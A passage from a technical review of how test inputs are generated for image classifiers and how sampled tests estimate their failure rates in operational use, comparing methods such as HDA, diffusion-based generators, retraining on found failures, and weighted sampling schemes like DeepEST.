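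| Feature Perturbations | early layers of the generator | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | the digit's outline | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

Nearly all the SVHN images Sinvad generated looked like house numbers, but only about one in eleven still looked like a five. Most of the tested model's apparent failures were therefore not shown to be mistakes, and many were probably correct answers.

The SVHN figures may exaggerate the tools' effect. Half of DLFuzz's valid pictures no longer matched their original label even though DLFuzz adds only faint noise, so some of the original photographs may have been hard to read. The results include no figures for unaltered photographs. This doubt matters less for MNIST, where people read 99% of DLFuzz's pictures as fives but only 58% of Sinvad's.

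### How HDA compared with the two alternatives

Huang and colleagues compared HDA with a method that filters by reconstruction probability and another that samples from the latent space. An input counts as valid if it scores above Dola and colleagues' threshold, whether or not people can recognise it. Distance is the largest change to any pixel, averaged over the failures.

| Collection | Method | Share valid | Distance from seed | Density |
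|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Threshold | 22.5% | 0.917 | 0.0018 |
| MNIST | Latent sampling | 98.5% | 0.558 | 0.0032 |
| MNIST | HDA | 99.3% | 0.076 | 0.0292 |
| SVHN | Threshold | 11.3% | 0.811 | 0.0026 |
| SVHN | Latent sampling | 100% | 0.252 | 0.0034 |
| SVHN | HDA | 100% | 0.029 | 0.0132 |

HDA ranks first or ties for first on every measure, but each measure needs careful interpretation. The threshold method's low validity must describe its output before filtering, since Dola and colleagues' algorithm discards everything below the threshold. The figure therefore reflects wasted generation effort rather than the validity of the inputs a tester would receive. Latent sampling scores almost as well as HDA, but its images both come from an autoencoder and are scored with one, which may favor them.

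The distances result from how the methods are designed, because only HDA limits how much each pixel can change. This measure therefore favours any method that stays near its seeds and penalises latent sampling for making larger changes, which is its main advantage.

Moving a picture too far can still change its correct label. On average, both alternatives moved pictures further than 0.369 on MNIST and 0.047 on SVHN, which is half the smallest distance between differently labelled pictures in each dataset. Huang and colleagues show one generated picture that started as a 7 and now looks like a 1.

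The density column mostly reflects the choice of seeds, because only HDA started from dense ones. A tester could start a latent search from HDA's seeds, but Huang and colleagues did not try this.

### Autoencoders, adversarial networks and diffusion models

Newer generators produce much better pictures than early autoencoders. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compared three kinds of generator using the same search. The first was a variational autoencoder, which started from real test pictures. The second was a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce pictures that another cannot distinguish from real ones. The third was Stable Diffusion, a large diffusion model that they trained further on each task. The last two started from random codes and took the intended label from a class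 name or a written prompt.

The tasks were MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet classes (teddy bears and pizzas). For each task, every generator produced 100 seeds, and Maryam and colleagues discarded those the classifier already misclassified. A genetic algorithm with a population of 25 then altered the codes of the remaining seeds for up to 250 rounds, stopping at the first misclassification. If a round brought no improvement, the next one made larger changes.

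Two people judged each failure, and 364 people took part. Maryam and colleagues ran the search with a small and a larger initial step size. This table gives the results for the larger one, showing how many failures people confirmed as valid pictures with the intended label:

| Task | Autoencoder | Adversarial network | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
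| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Human assessors confirmed only about a third of the 1,104 failures. In the rest, the input was invalid, it showed something else, or the assessors disagreed about it. On SVHN, the diffusion model ranked first by number of failures found but last by number confirmed.

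Diffusion models did best on the more complex pictures and badly on digits. Maryam and colleagues suggest that small, simple pictures have too little detail for the diffusion process to use. The autoencoder had few usable seeds on ImageNet because the classifier often misclassified its blurry pictures before the search began.

Diffusion is also slow. Generating one MNIST image took 961 milliseconds, compared with 0.27 milliseconds for the autoencoder. With a population of 25 and an average of 27 rounds, finding one failure would take about 11 minutes with the diffusion model if it generated the images one at a time.

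Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or labels across all the generators, but the results differ by case. With the larger step, confirmed failures from the diffusion model rose from 29 to 37 on CIFAR-10 but fell from 15 to 4 on SVHN.

They also kept each number in a code within the range they had observed for that generator. This excludes extreme individual values but still allows extreme combinations of values. Their adversarial network's codes for the smaller pictures have 100 dimensions. If these codes follow a standard Gaussian, most lie about 10 from the centre. A code with a 3 in every position could pass the check although it lies 30 from the centre, where practically no codes occur.

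Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tried a stricter control called truncation, which pulls every code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

The parameter ψ sets how much of its distance from the average a latent code keeps, so ψ = 1 leaves the code unchanged and ψ = 0.6 keeps 60% of that distance. The experiment used StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network, with 25 failures collected at each setting. Two assessors decided whether each picture was a valid example of its intended class. Diversity is the average perceptual difference between the pictures they judged valid.

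| Collection | ψ | Confirmed | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 11 of 25 | 0.194 |
| MNIST | 0.6 | 20 of 25 | 0.152 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 17 of 25 | 0.143 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 13 of 25 | 0.424 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 17 of 25 | 0.383 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 16 of 25 | 0.338 |

With so few pictures, the CIFAR-10 improvement could easily be due to chance, but the MNIST improvement is more convincing. On Fashion-MNIST, people accepted at least 92% of the pictures at every fixed setting, which left little to improve.

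Truncation makes generated images easier to recognise by making them more average, but testing by operational profile needs images that vary as much as real users' handwriting. Truncation also moves codes towards the centre of the latent space, where probability density is highest but few sampled codes fall. A tester who truncates strongly may get clean labels but miss the untidy digits that users often write.

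### Valid, natural-looking and likely in use

Riccio and Tonella point out that validity and realism are different. A digitally altered dog may look extremely unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal. Neither property shows how often users will send such a picture. Here is how all three properties could apply to the invented reader of payment slips:

| Input | Valid | Natural-looking | Likely in use |
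|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zero | yes | yes | yes |
| Barred seven, where hardly anyone writes one | yes | yes | no |
| Zero with a computed noise pattern | yes | no | no |
| Zero with a streak from a common scanner fault | yes | no | yes |
| Empty box on a slip | no | yes | yes |
| Photograph of a shoe | no | yes | no |

A filter that keeps only natural-looking pictures might remove those with scanner streaks, although customers' slips contain such streaks every day. A filter that keeps only valid pictures removes the empty boxes, which have no correct digit but still reach the system. Dola and colleagues suggest putting a detector in front of the network to return an error for unfamiliar inputs. The tester would then check the network on familiar inputs and the detector on a wider range, which could include empty boxes.

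Each property also needs its own evidence. People can judge whether a picture is valid, what label it should have and how natural it looks. Measures of image quality can substitute for their ratings of naturalness and take less effort. Only information about how the system is used, such as a log or a well-founded model of the users, can show whether the picture is likely to occur in practice.

Comparisons of generators often fail to measure whether a person would recognise a generated image, whether a user would submit it, or both. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025), for example, scores four tools on defects found, attack success, perceptual difference and size of change, but measures neither of these properties.

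Generated test pictures have quickly become more realistic. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) start from random noise and train a small extra network for each test to steer a diffusion model until its picture causes the desired failure. They report 20% to 100% more relevant failures than earlier generators in similar time, and people rated the pictures up to 90% more realistic. But even a perfectly realistic picture can show something that is rare where the model will be used, such as a barred seven.

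A generator could help find likely inputs if the tester fitted it to a log of use and drew codes at random from the distribution it had learned. If the fit was good, the generated pictures would occur roughly as often as similar ones in the log. A search for failures does not preserve these frequencies, and some tools are designed to find rare combinations of features. For example, if one logged digit in 10,000 is a barred seven, random draws should produce barred sevens at about that rate, but a search could return hardly anything else if the classifier misreads barred sevens and little else.

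## Whether the failures found are likely, and what repairing them does

HDA starts from real pictures in dense regions and changes them only slightly, so the failures it finds should be more likely to occur in use than those found by most other methods. Huang and colleagues published two sets of results that help to check this. They estimated how often random changes to a seed make the model fail, and compared networks before and after retraining on the failures.

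### How often random changes cause a failure

For each group of seeds, Huang and colleagues report the mean of log(1 − R), where R is the local robustness around a seed and 1 − R is the share of the ball around the seed that the model misclassifies.

This share can be far too small to measure by trying random pictures. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimated it by splitting one rare event into a series of more common ones. Their program draws random pictures from the ball and keeps the tenth that come closest to failing. It copies these and moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that takes a copy further from failing than the level already reached. It then keeps the closest tenth again, and repeats these steps until the pictures fail. Ten rounds correspond to a probability of about one in 10 billion. On a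 small network that predicts car collisions, the program found a failure for all 172 properties known to have one, while ten billion random samples missed eight of them.

Webb and colleagues write "log₁₀" when they mean base 10 and give their smallest probability as exp(−250), so a plain "log" is almost certainly the natural logarithm. In their image experiments, every picture in the ball is equally likely. If Huang and colleagues kept both conventions, their figures convert as follows:

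| Collection | Mean log, random seeds | Mean log, selected seeds | Typical failure share, selected seeds | Ordinary test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −64.7 | −22.1 | 2 × 10^-10 | 1.3% |
| SVHN | −53.3 | −8.3 | 0.0003 | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | −13.8 | −2.5 | 0.08 | 11.7% |
| CelebA | −17.7 | −1.6 | 0.20 | 9.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | −15.0 | −1.2 | 0.29 | 9.3% |

With base 10, the shares would be smaller still.

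On the last three collections, random noise makes a typical selected seed fail between 8% and 29% of the time, which could matter to users. On MNIST, a typical selected seed fails on about one noisy copy in 4 billion, so a machine that read 100,000 such copies a day would make this mistake about once in 110 years. Zhao and colleagues proposed operational adversarial examples to avoid wasting effort on such unlikely failures.

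A likely seed can therefore have a very unlikely failure near it. Suppose 1% of the inputs to the invented digit reader fall around one ordinary zero, where the failure share is 2 × 10^-10, and 0.01% fall around an unusual seven, where it is 0.2. The zero's region adds 2 × 10^-12 to the failure probability, and the seven's region adds 2 × 10^-5, ten million times as much.

These shares describe typical seeds, and the average may be much higher. If one seed in 100 failed on half of its ball and the rest never failed, the average share would be 0.5%, but the mean log would still be about −69, because the estimator that Huang and colleagues used goes no lower than −70.

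Results for CIFAR-10 suggest that failures are this concentrated. In *PRBench*, a comparison of training methods, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) added random noise of up to 0.03 to each test picture 100 times. A normally trained network misclassified 2.4% of the noisy copies of pictures it had classified correctly without noise. For about 90% of those pictures, it classified at least 99% of the noisy copies correctly, so at least three-fifths of the failures came from the remaining tenth. This is a good reason to look for fragile seeds, provided the tester then checks how often they fail.

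### Why an invisible change can be an improbable one

HDA's search rewards pictures that differ little from the seed, as if smaller changes were always more probable, but under uniform noise they can be less probable. If each of 1,024 pixels changes independently by a random amount of up to 0.1, the mean squared error almost always lies between 0.0030 and 0.0037 (ignoring the limits at black and white). A picture with half that error looks more like the seed, but random noise would almost never produce it.

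Uniform noise is only a convention. A shadow or a smear darkens many neighbouring pixels together, which independent noise almost never does, so real disturbances could cause these failures more or less often than the table indicates. To find out, a tester would have to record how scanners and cameras alter pictures in use.

### Retraining on the failures

Huang and colleagues drew 10,000 seeds from their estimated distribution and searched around them for failures with HDA and four other methods: the gradient attack PGD, coverage-guided testing, Dola and colleagues' threshold method, and sampling from the latent space. They added 500, 5,000 or 50,000 of these failures to the training data and trained the existing networks for ten more passes.

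To score the result, they found one further failure of the original network around each seed. Their robustness score is the share of these failures that the retrained network classifies correctly, weighted by the density around the seed. With 50,000 added failures, the results were:

| Source of the added failures | MNIST, test accuracy | MNIST, robustness score | SVHN, test accuracy | SVHN, robustness score |
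|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 98.7% | 0% | 94.9% | 0% |
| PGD | 96.9% | 90.5% | 63.8% | 70.1% |
| Coverage-guided | 98.4% | 71.1% | 76.4% | 56.6% |
| Threshold | 97.1% | 51.1% | 72.2% | 18.2% |
| Latent sampling | 97.1% | 55.4% | 78.2% | 24.0% |
| HDA | 98.2% | 99.1% | 80.6% | 91.3% |

HDA had the highest robustness score and kept more test accuracy than PGD on both collections and at all three sizes. Huang and colleagues explain that the network is only slightly wrong about HDA's failures, so a small adjustment is enough to correct them.

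Other methods sometimes kept more accuracy than HDA. Coverage-guided testing did so on MNIST at all three sizes, and with 500 failures it raised accuracy slightly, to 98.9%. On SVHN with 500 failures, the threshold method (94.8%) and coverage-guided testing (94.1%) both did better than HDA (93.9%).

Wrong labels may have handicapped the threshold method and latent sampling, since both can change which digit a picture shows.

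Even with HDA, the loss of accuracy on SVHN is large. The network misclassified about one in 20 ordinary pictures before retraining and one in five afterwards, although its accuracy on the training data was still 94.4%. Huang and colleagues also trained SVHN networks on PGD's altered pictures in the usual way, rather than adjusting finished ones, and these had a test accuracy of 90.3%. So robustness doesn't require a loss of 14 points, and some of that loss probably comes from how they retrained the networks.

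### When the repair is worth its cost

Whether users gain depends on how often they send pictures like the scoring failures. Let s be the share of inputs in use that are of this kind, and assume that the rest resemble the test set. The original network gets all of the first group wrong. Retraining corrects a share R of them but loses D of the accuracy on the others, so it pays only if sR is greater than (1 − s)D. This gives

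s > D / (D + R)

Huang and colleagues did not calculate this break-even point, but it follows from their figures for HDA:

| Collection | Failures added | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Robustness score | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 500 | 0.21 | 89.7% | 0.2% |
| MNIST | 5,000 | 0.31 | 96.7% | 0.3% |
| MNIST | 50,000 | 0.52 | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| SVHN | 500 | 1.00 | 51.2% | 1.9% |
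| SVHN | 5,000 | 6.19 | 86.9% | 6.7% |
| SVHN | 50,000 | 14.26 | 91.3% | 13.5% |

Retraining on 50,000 SVHN failures helps users only if the original network misreads more than 13.5% of the pictures they send because of a faint change. That is hard to believe when the network's error rate on ordinary pictures is 5.1%.

Even users above that threshold would usually be better off with less retraining. Retraining on 50,000 failures instead of 5,000 lowers accuracy by another 8.1 points and raises the robustness score by only 4.4 points, so it is worthwhile only if such pictures make up at least about 65% of inputs.

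The failure shares above suggest that the MNIST thresholds are harder to reach than they look. Even if every digit in use carried random noise and was as fragile as a typical selected seed, only two inputs in 10 billion would fail, about one ten-millionth of the lowest threshold. On SVHN, the typical share is 0.03%, about 1/75 of the lowest threshold. These comparisons put the burden of proof on anyone who says retraining helps users. They don't prove that it harms them, because a few very fragile seeds could raise the average share and real disturbances may be worse than uniform noise.

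The size of the added set helps explain the loss. SVHN has 73,257 training pictures, so 50,000 failures make up 41% of the enlarged set. If each picture counts equally, the network trains as though 41% of inputs in use were failures of this kind. Huang and colleagues chose a large proportion deliberately, because they worried the original data would otherwise outweigh the failures. If such failures made up 0.03% of inputs in use, each one should count about 1/2,700 as much as an ordinary training picture. A repair weighted this way would barely change the network, which is right for failures this rare.

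### Why the robustness score favours HDA

The original network misread every picture used for scoring, so its score starts at 0%. A network that misread only one noisy picture in 4 billion would also start at 0%. A rise from 0% to 99% therefore doesn't measure how much the failure probability fell.

The choice of scoring pictures also favours HDA. Huang and colleagues selected them for closeness to the seed, which is what HDA's search rewards, and found them around the same 10,000 seeds. A network retrained on HDA's failures has therefore already trained on pictures very similar to the scoring ones, while PGD's failures are a different kind of picture. PGD might well have scored higher than HDA if the scoring pictures had been generated with PGD.

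Familiar seeds can't explain the whole result, though. The 5,000 failures from HDA came from only 1,000 seeds, so about nine-tenths of the scoring pictures lay around seeds not used in the retraining. The network still corrected 97% of them on MNIST and 87% on SVHN. This is good evidence that repairing one failure can also fix many similar ones, as the idea of a failure region requires.

The score also can't reveal failures introduced by retraining, because Huang and colleagues found the scoring pictures beforehand. The network may have learned to handle those pictures while becoming vulnerable to others in the same balls. *Arachne* (2019), which repairs a network by searching for better values of selected weights, notes that retraining may correct one mistake but make right answers wrong. Webb and colleagues saw a related effect on MNIST while training a network to resist changes of up to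 0.1. After about 20 passes, its robustness to changes of 0.3 began to fall.

A fairer test would set aside labelled pictures from real use and not use them to choose seeds or retrain. Each method would get the same amount of labelling and computing, and one of the methods would be retraining on pictures drawn at random from use. The tester would compare the failure probability before and after retraining, counting ordinary mistakes as well as those caused by disturbances. A fresh search on each retrained network would show whether the failures had only moved to other inputs.

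The number of pictures limits what such a test can establish. If a network makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen pictures, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure probability is below one in 1,000. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) recommends exact statistical tests like this because approximate estimates can miss important failures and make a network look more robust than it is.

### Scoring repairs on random noise

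Later studies have tried parts of this fairer test. Zhang and colleagues, one of whom is also an author of HDA, compared 13 training methods on seven collections. They scored the methods on randomly drawn noise, so the original network no longer starts at zero. They found that training on deliberately chosen failures, as PGD training does, usually protects against random noise better than methods designed for that purpose. They cautiously suggest that those methods may be of little practical need.

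Their noise score counts only pictures that the network classifies correctly without noise. A network that gives up on difficult pictures can score well because those pictures drop out of the count. For users, the mistakes on clean pictures matter too. Multiplying the two published figures gives approximately the share of all noisy pictures that each network gets right. These are the results for one type of network on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise:

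| Training | No noise | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.08 | Noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| With Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| With PGD failures | 83.8% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

(The products slightly understate the true shares, because noise occasionally corrects a mistake.)

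At noise of up to 0.03, PGD training has the best noise score of the four, at 99.6%, but its network makes more than twice as many mistakes as the ordinary one. Training with Gaussian noise does at least as well as PGD training at every level in the table. Adding random noise to the training pictures is simple and takes about a tenth of PGD's training time. *PRBench* traces this remedy to *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019). The best choice among the first three rows depends on how noisy the pictures in use are, so the tester needs the profile to choose both the repair and the tests.

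### Giving failures the weight they have in use

Zhao and colleagues wanted retraining to account for how likely each failure is, but left the method open. Huang and colleagues retrained with an existing method and also left a repair tailored to the distribution for future work.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) comes closer. Its method samples altered pictures, more often those on which the network does badly, and then gives the most extreme ones less weight in training. In theory, weights of exp(−cf) exactly cancel the bias in the sampling, so the network learns as if the changes had come from the chosen noise distribution. Here f is the network's loss on a picture, and c is how strongly the sampling favours high losses.

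In practice, these weights made the network ignore almost all the difficult pictures, so the program replaces c with a much smaller number, such as 0.001. At 0.001, a picture with a loss 10 higher than another's gets only 1% less weight. Unsurprisingly, the weights then make little difference. On CIFAR-10, they raised the share of correct answers that survived noise at a scale of 0.1 from 94.9% to 95.5%.

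Compared with ordinary training, the full method raised that share from 49.8% to 95.5% but lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 93.8% to 82.4%. If the noise score again leaves out pictures that the network misclassifies without noise, the method classifies more inputs correctly overall only when more than about 26% of them carry noise that strong. The weights also reflect only how likely changes around a picture are, not how often users send pictures like it, which is the other half of the operational profile.

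A developer can collect failing pictures from use and repair the model with them. *DeepRepair* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2020) starts from a small number of failures caused by conditions such as weather and blur, and applies the visual style of those pictures to the training data. Across 15 kinds of degradation, it reports better accuracy on both degraded and clean pictures. This is more encouraging than a repair that improves one but worsens the other, although the 15 kinds are not weighted by how often each occurs in any particular application.

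In *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023) evaluated their repair by measuring accuracy in simulated use. They trained a digit classifier on 1,000 MNIST images and gave it 1,000 new ones in each of eight cycles. From the fourth cycle, they swapped the labels of 2s and 7s, and accuracy fell from 86% to 70%.

An automatic check detected the drop because it used the digits expected on each of three imaginary forms, and 2s and 7s belonged on different forms. It then triggered the labelling of 500 recent pictures, half chosen at random and half with a preference for those the network was likely to get wrong. After three such rounds, the network trained only on the 1,500 new pictures and reached 89% accuracy. A different check, which used only the network and its training data, never triggered the labelling, and accuracy stayed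 at about 70%.

The experiment shows that retraining on recent inputs can restore accuracy in use, although swapping two labels is an artificial change. The final network may have ended up more accurate than the first because it had 1,500 training pictures instead of 1,000. Guerriero and colleagues did not compare their choice of pictures with 500 drawn entirely at random, so it is unclear how much the preference for likely mistakes contributed to the repair.

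## Weighted sampling that finds failures and still measures their rate

Weighted sampling finds many failures and measures their rate with the same tests. The tester draws suspicious inputs more often than users send them, gives every other input some chance of being drawn, and then corrects the estimated failure rate for the difference. Testing only the most suspicious inputs would not show how often the model fails in use, and drawing inputs at random would find few failures to repair.

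### Correcting for the choice of tests

Suppose a company has recorded 10,000 inputs to a classifier, and an automatic check flags 100 of them as suspicious. The classifier fails on 50 of the flagged inputs and on 99 of the other 9,900, so its failure probability is 1.49%. The tester does not know this and can label only 200 inputs.

Drawing 200 inputs uniformly finds about three failures. Drawing 100 from each group finds about 51, of which 50 are in the flagged group. But 51 failures in 200 tests is a rate of 25.5%, about 17 times the true rate, because half the tests came from the flagged group, which makes up only 1% of the inputs.

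To correct this, the tester gives each test an importance weight:

w(x) = Q(x) / S(x)

Q(x) is the probability of the input in use, and S(x) is the probability that a test picks it. Here Q(x) is 1/10,000 for every input. Half the tests go to the 100 flagged inputs, so each of those has an S(x) of 1/200 and a weight of 0.02. Each of the others has an S(x) of 1/19,800 and a weight of 1.98. The estimated failure probability is the total weight of the failures divided by the number of tests:

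θ ≈ (50 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98) / 200 = 0.0149

If the tester repeated this many times, the estimates would average to the true value, however good or bad the flags were. This only requires S(x) to be above zero for every input that can fail in use. A ranked list that keeps only the top seeds breaks this condition.

Bad flags do affect precision. The standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, depends on how the tester divides the 200 labels:

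| Division of the 200 labels | Failures found | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform draws | 3 | 0.86 |
| 100 flagged, 100 others | 51 | 0.99 |
| 10 flagged, 190 others | 7 | 0.73 |

The equal split finds 17 times as many failures as uniform draws but measures the failure rate slightly less precisely, because it leaves only 100 tests for the inputs that make up 99% of use. Each failure among those tests raises the estimate by 0.99 percentage points. There is a 37% chance that they contain no failures, in which case the tester reports a rate of about 0.5%.

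The last row is close to the best division for measurement, which gives each group tests in proportion to its share of use multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. This division finds more failures than uniform draws and measures their rate better. But it finds far fewer failures than the equal split, so the tester has to decide whether finding failures or measuring their rate matters more.

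The conflict disappears when nearly all failures are among the flagged inputs. If only one in 10,000 unflagged inputs failed, the equal split would have a standard error of 0.11 points, compared with 0.50 for uniform draws.

### Li and colleagues' representative samples

In many applications, labels are the main expense. A hospital testing a classifier on its own scans, for example, may need a biopsy to find out whether a tumour is malignant. In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) therefore tried to measure a model's accuracy on recorded data with as few labels as possible, rather than to find more failures.

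Their first method used the model's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives to any label. They divided the recorded inputs into the most confident 80%, the next 10% and the least confident 10%, and took 20%, 40% and 40% of the sample from these groups. A result from the most confident group therefore has a weight of 4, and any other result has a weight of 0.25.

On three ordinary MNIST networks, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) was between 20% and 38% of the variance with uniform draws. Li and colleagues then trained networks on data in which they had swapped the labels of two digits, such as 8 and 0. For these networks, the variance was 2.9 to 3.8 times as high as with uniform draws.

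That is about what one would expect if confidence carried no information. With the same failure rate in all three groups, the ratio of the variances would be

0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25

A network that has learned to misclassify 8s as 0s does so confidently, and its mistakes therefore fall in the high-confidence group, which has few tests and large weights. Testing on recorded data is most useful when the model no longer fits its operating environment, which is also when its confidence is least reliable.

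Their preferred method, cross-entropy sampling, looks at the last layer of units before the network's output. It picks a sample in which those units behave as they do over all the recorded data:

1. Divide each unit's range of outputs into 20 sections and count how often the recorded inputs fall in each.
2. Pick 30 inputs at random.
3. Draw 300 random groups of five inputs. Add the group that brings the sample's frequencies closest to those of all the recorded data.
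4. Repeat the third step until the labelling budget runs out, then label the sample and calculate the plain share of correct answers.

Closeness means a low cross-entropy, −Σ P(z) log P_T(z), averaged over the units. P(z) is the share of recorded inputs in section z, and P_T(z) is the same share for the sample.

Li and colleagues ran 20 experiments on handwritten digits, ImageNet photographs and steering angles predicted from pictures of the road. The variance was 0.375 to 0.708 times that of uniform draws, so about half as many labels gave the same precision. The method also worked on the networks with swapped labels (0.380 to 0.499). It helped least on a digit network that was already 98.7% accurate. Choosing 100 ImageNet photographs took seven minutes, which is little time if each label needs an expert.

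This method uses no weights, because the sample is supposed to resemble the full set of inputs. But the algorithm matches each unit's outputs separately, not their combinations, so the sample isn't guaranteed to have the right share of failures. Even if it does, a model that fails on one in 100 inputs will show about two failures among 200 labeled inputs, which is too few to learn much from.

### DeepEST

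In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) aimed to sample many failures and correct for the resulting bias afterwards. Their method, DeepEST, gives each recorded input a suspicion score. One version bases the score on low confidence, and two others use surprise scores, which measure how much the network's internal activations for an input differ from those for the training data. The fourth multiplies the confidence by one minus a surprise score and treats the product as the probability of a correct answer.

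The method then works through the budget one label at a time:

1. Draw the first input uniformly.
2. For each later test, choose between two kinds of draw. With probability 0.8, draw an input using weights based on the suspicion scores, which are zero for inputs that do not pass a threshold. With probability 0.2, draw uniformly from all the inputs left.
3. Label the input and record a 1 if the model fails and a 0 if it does not.
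4. Estimate the failure probability by adding the failures found earlier to the new result divided by its chance of selection, and dividing the total by the number of recorded inputs.
5. When the budget runs out, average the estimates from all the steps.

In symbols, with N recorded inputs, the estimate at step k is

z_k = (1/N) (Σ y_j + y_k/q_k), where the sum covers the earlier tests

Here y is the result of a test, and q_k is the chance that step k would pick that input. Guerriero and colleagues call the sampling adaptive, although the published formula for choosing the next test doesn't use the results of earlier ones.

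The uniform draws limit the weights by giving every remaining input at least a fifth of the chance it would have in a uniform sample, so no weight can be much above 5. Even so, in the example with 10,000 inputs, an unflagged failure early in the run would add about 2.5 percentage points to the final estimate after 200 tests, which is more than the true failure rate of 1.49%.

Guerriero and colleagues tested five combinations of network and dataset, using the 10,000 test pictures of each collection as the recorded data. They labelled 200 pictures per run and repeated each run 30 times. These are the average numbers of failures found:

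| Network and collection | Accuracy | Uniform draws | Cross-entropy sampling | DeepEST, confidence | DeepEST, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST | 99.1% | 1.9 | 2.2 | 44.6 | 11.9 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 98.7% | 2.8 | 2.0 | 65.1 | 24.1 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 80.7% | 37.9 | 33.8 | 106.1 | 70.8 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 12.6 | 13.0 | 85.0 | 24.9 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 70.5% | 57.3 | 55.8 | 131.2 | 108.7 |

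With confidence as the score, DeepEST found almost half of the failures in the MNIST data by labelling 2% of the pictures. Across its four versions, it found between 1.1 and 32 times as many failures as cross-entropy sampling.

The next table gives the average squared error of the accuracy estimates as a multiple of the error with uniform draws, so a figure below 1 is an improvement:

| Network and collection | Cross-entropy sampling | DeepEST, confidence | DeepEST, combined score |
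|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST | 1.12 | 1.23 | 0.13 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.40 | 1.58 | 0.06 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 1.58 | 0.36 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 1.10 | 7.24 | 1.97 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 1.20 | 3.34 | 1.45 |

The version that found the most failures estimated accuracy less well than uniform sampling every time. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, its 200 labels gave an estimate about as good as 28 random labels would. The combined score found fewer failures but gave much better estimates on the first three networks, probably because it flags more inputs. Both versions flag inputs that score below 0.7, and the combined score multiplies the confidence by another number below 1, so it leaves fewer failures unflagged.

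Cross-entropy sampling clearly beat uniform draws on only one of the five, a weaker result than Li and colleagues reported. All these ratios are rough because they come from only 30 repetitions, but it would be unwise to expect the method to halve the number of labels needed.

### Using the same labels to measure and repair

A tester can use the failures in a weighted sample to retrain the model. Guerriero and colleagues tested a retraining cycle on digits with swapped labels. A round began when the automatic check's estimate of accuracy fell more than five percentage points below the accuracy measured before release, or below 80%. DeepEST then chose 500 pictures for people to label. The cycle used these labels to estimate accuracy again before adding them to the training data.

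In the three cycles that needed labels, DeepEST was more accurate than the automatic check:

| Cycle | True accuracy | Automatic check | DeepEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.0% | 67.8% | 71.3% |
| 5 | 72.6% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| 6 | 78.1% | 72.5% | 78.4% |

This is an easy test, however, because 500 labels covered half of the 1,000 inputs in each cycle. In most applications, nobody could label half of what users send. The figures are averages over five runs.

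The experiment also shows how weighted samples can mislead anyone who forgets the weights. The new labels went into both the training set and the verification set, which developers use to check a model before release. In the seventh cycle, the retrained network scored 81.8% on the verification set but 88.8% in simulated use. The verification set probably contained too many difficult digits by then, for the same reason that the raw failure rate in the example was 25.5%. A developer who trusted the lower score might have kept retraining a network that was already good enough.

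The cycle draws a fresh sample each time, as it should, because the old estimate describes the network before the repair.

### When the model is confidently wrong

In *DeepSample*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) compared eight sampling methods, including DeepEST and cross-entropy sampling. They trained nine classifiers from scratch, three each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and held back between 15,000 and 60,500 pictures as the recorded data. They also used two networks that predict steering angles. With five sample sizes and 30 repetitions, the comparison took 33,000 runs.

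The simplest of the new methods draws each input with a probability proportional to its suspicion score and then applies the importance weights. A stratified method divides the inputs into ten groups with similar scores and takes more tests from large groups and those with widely varying scores. A two-stage method chooses a group in proportion to its total score and then picks any member of it at random. With confidence as the score, the average numbers of failures in 200 tests were:

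| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draws | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 15.6 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
| Stratified | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| Proportional to score | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| Two-stage | 69.5 | 108.9 | 141.5 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

The score matters as much as the method. On MNIST, the proportional method found only about 25 failures when it used a surprise score instead of confidence.

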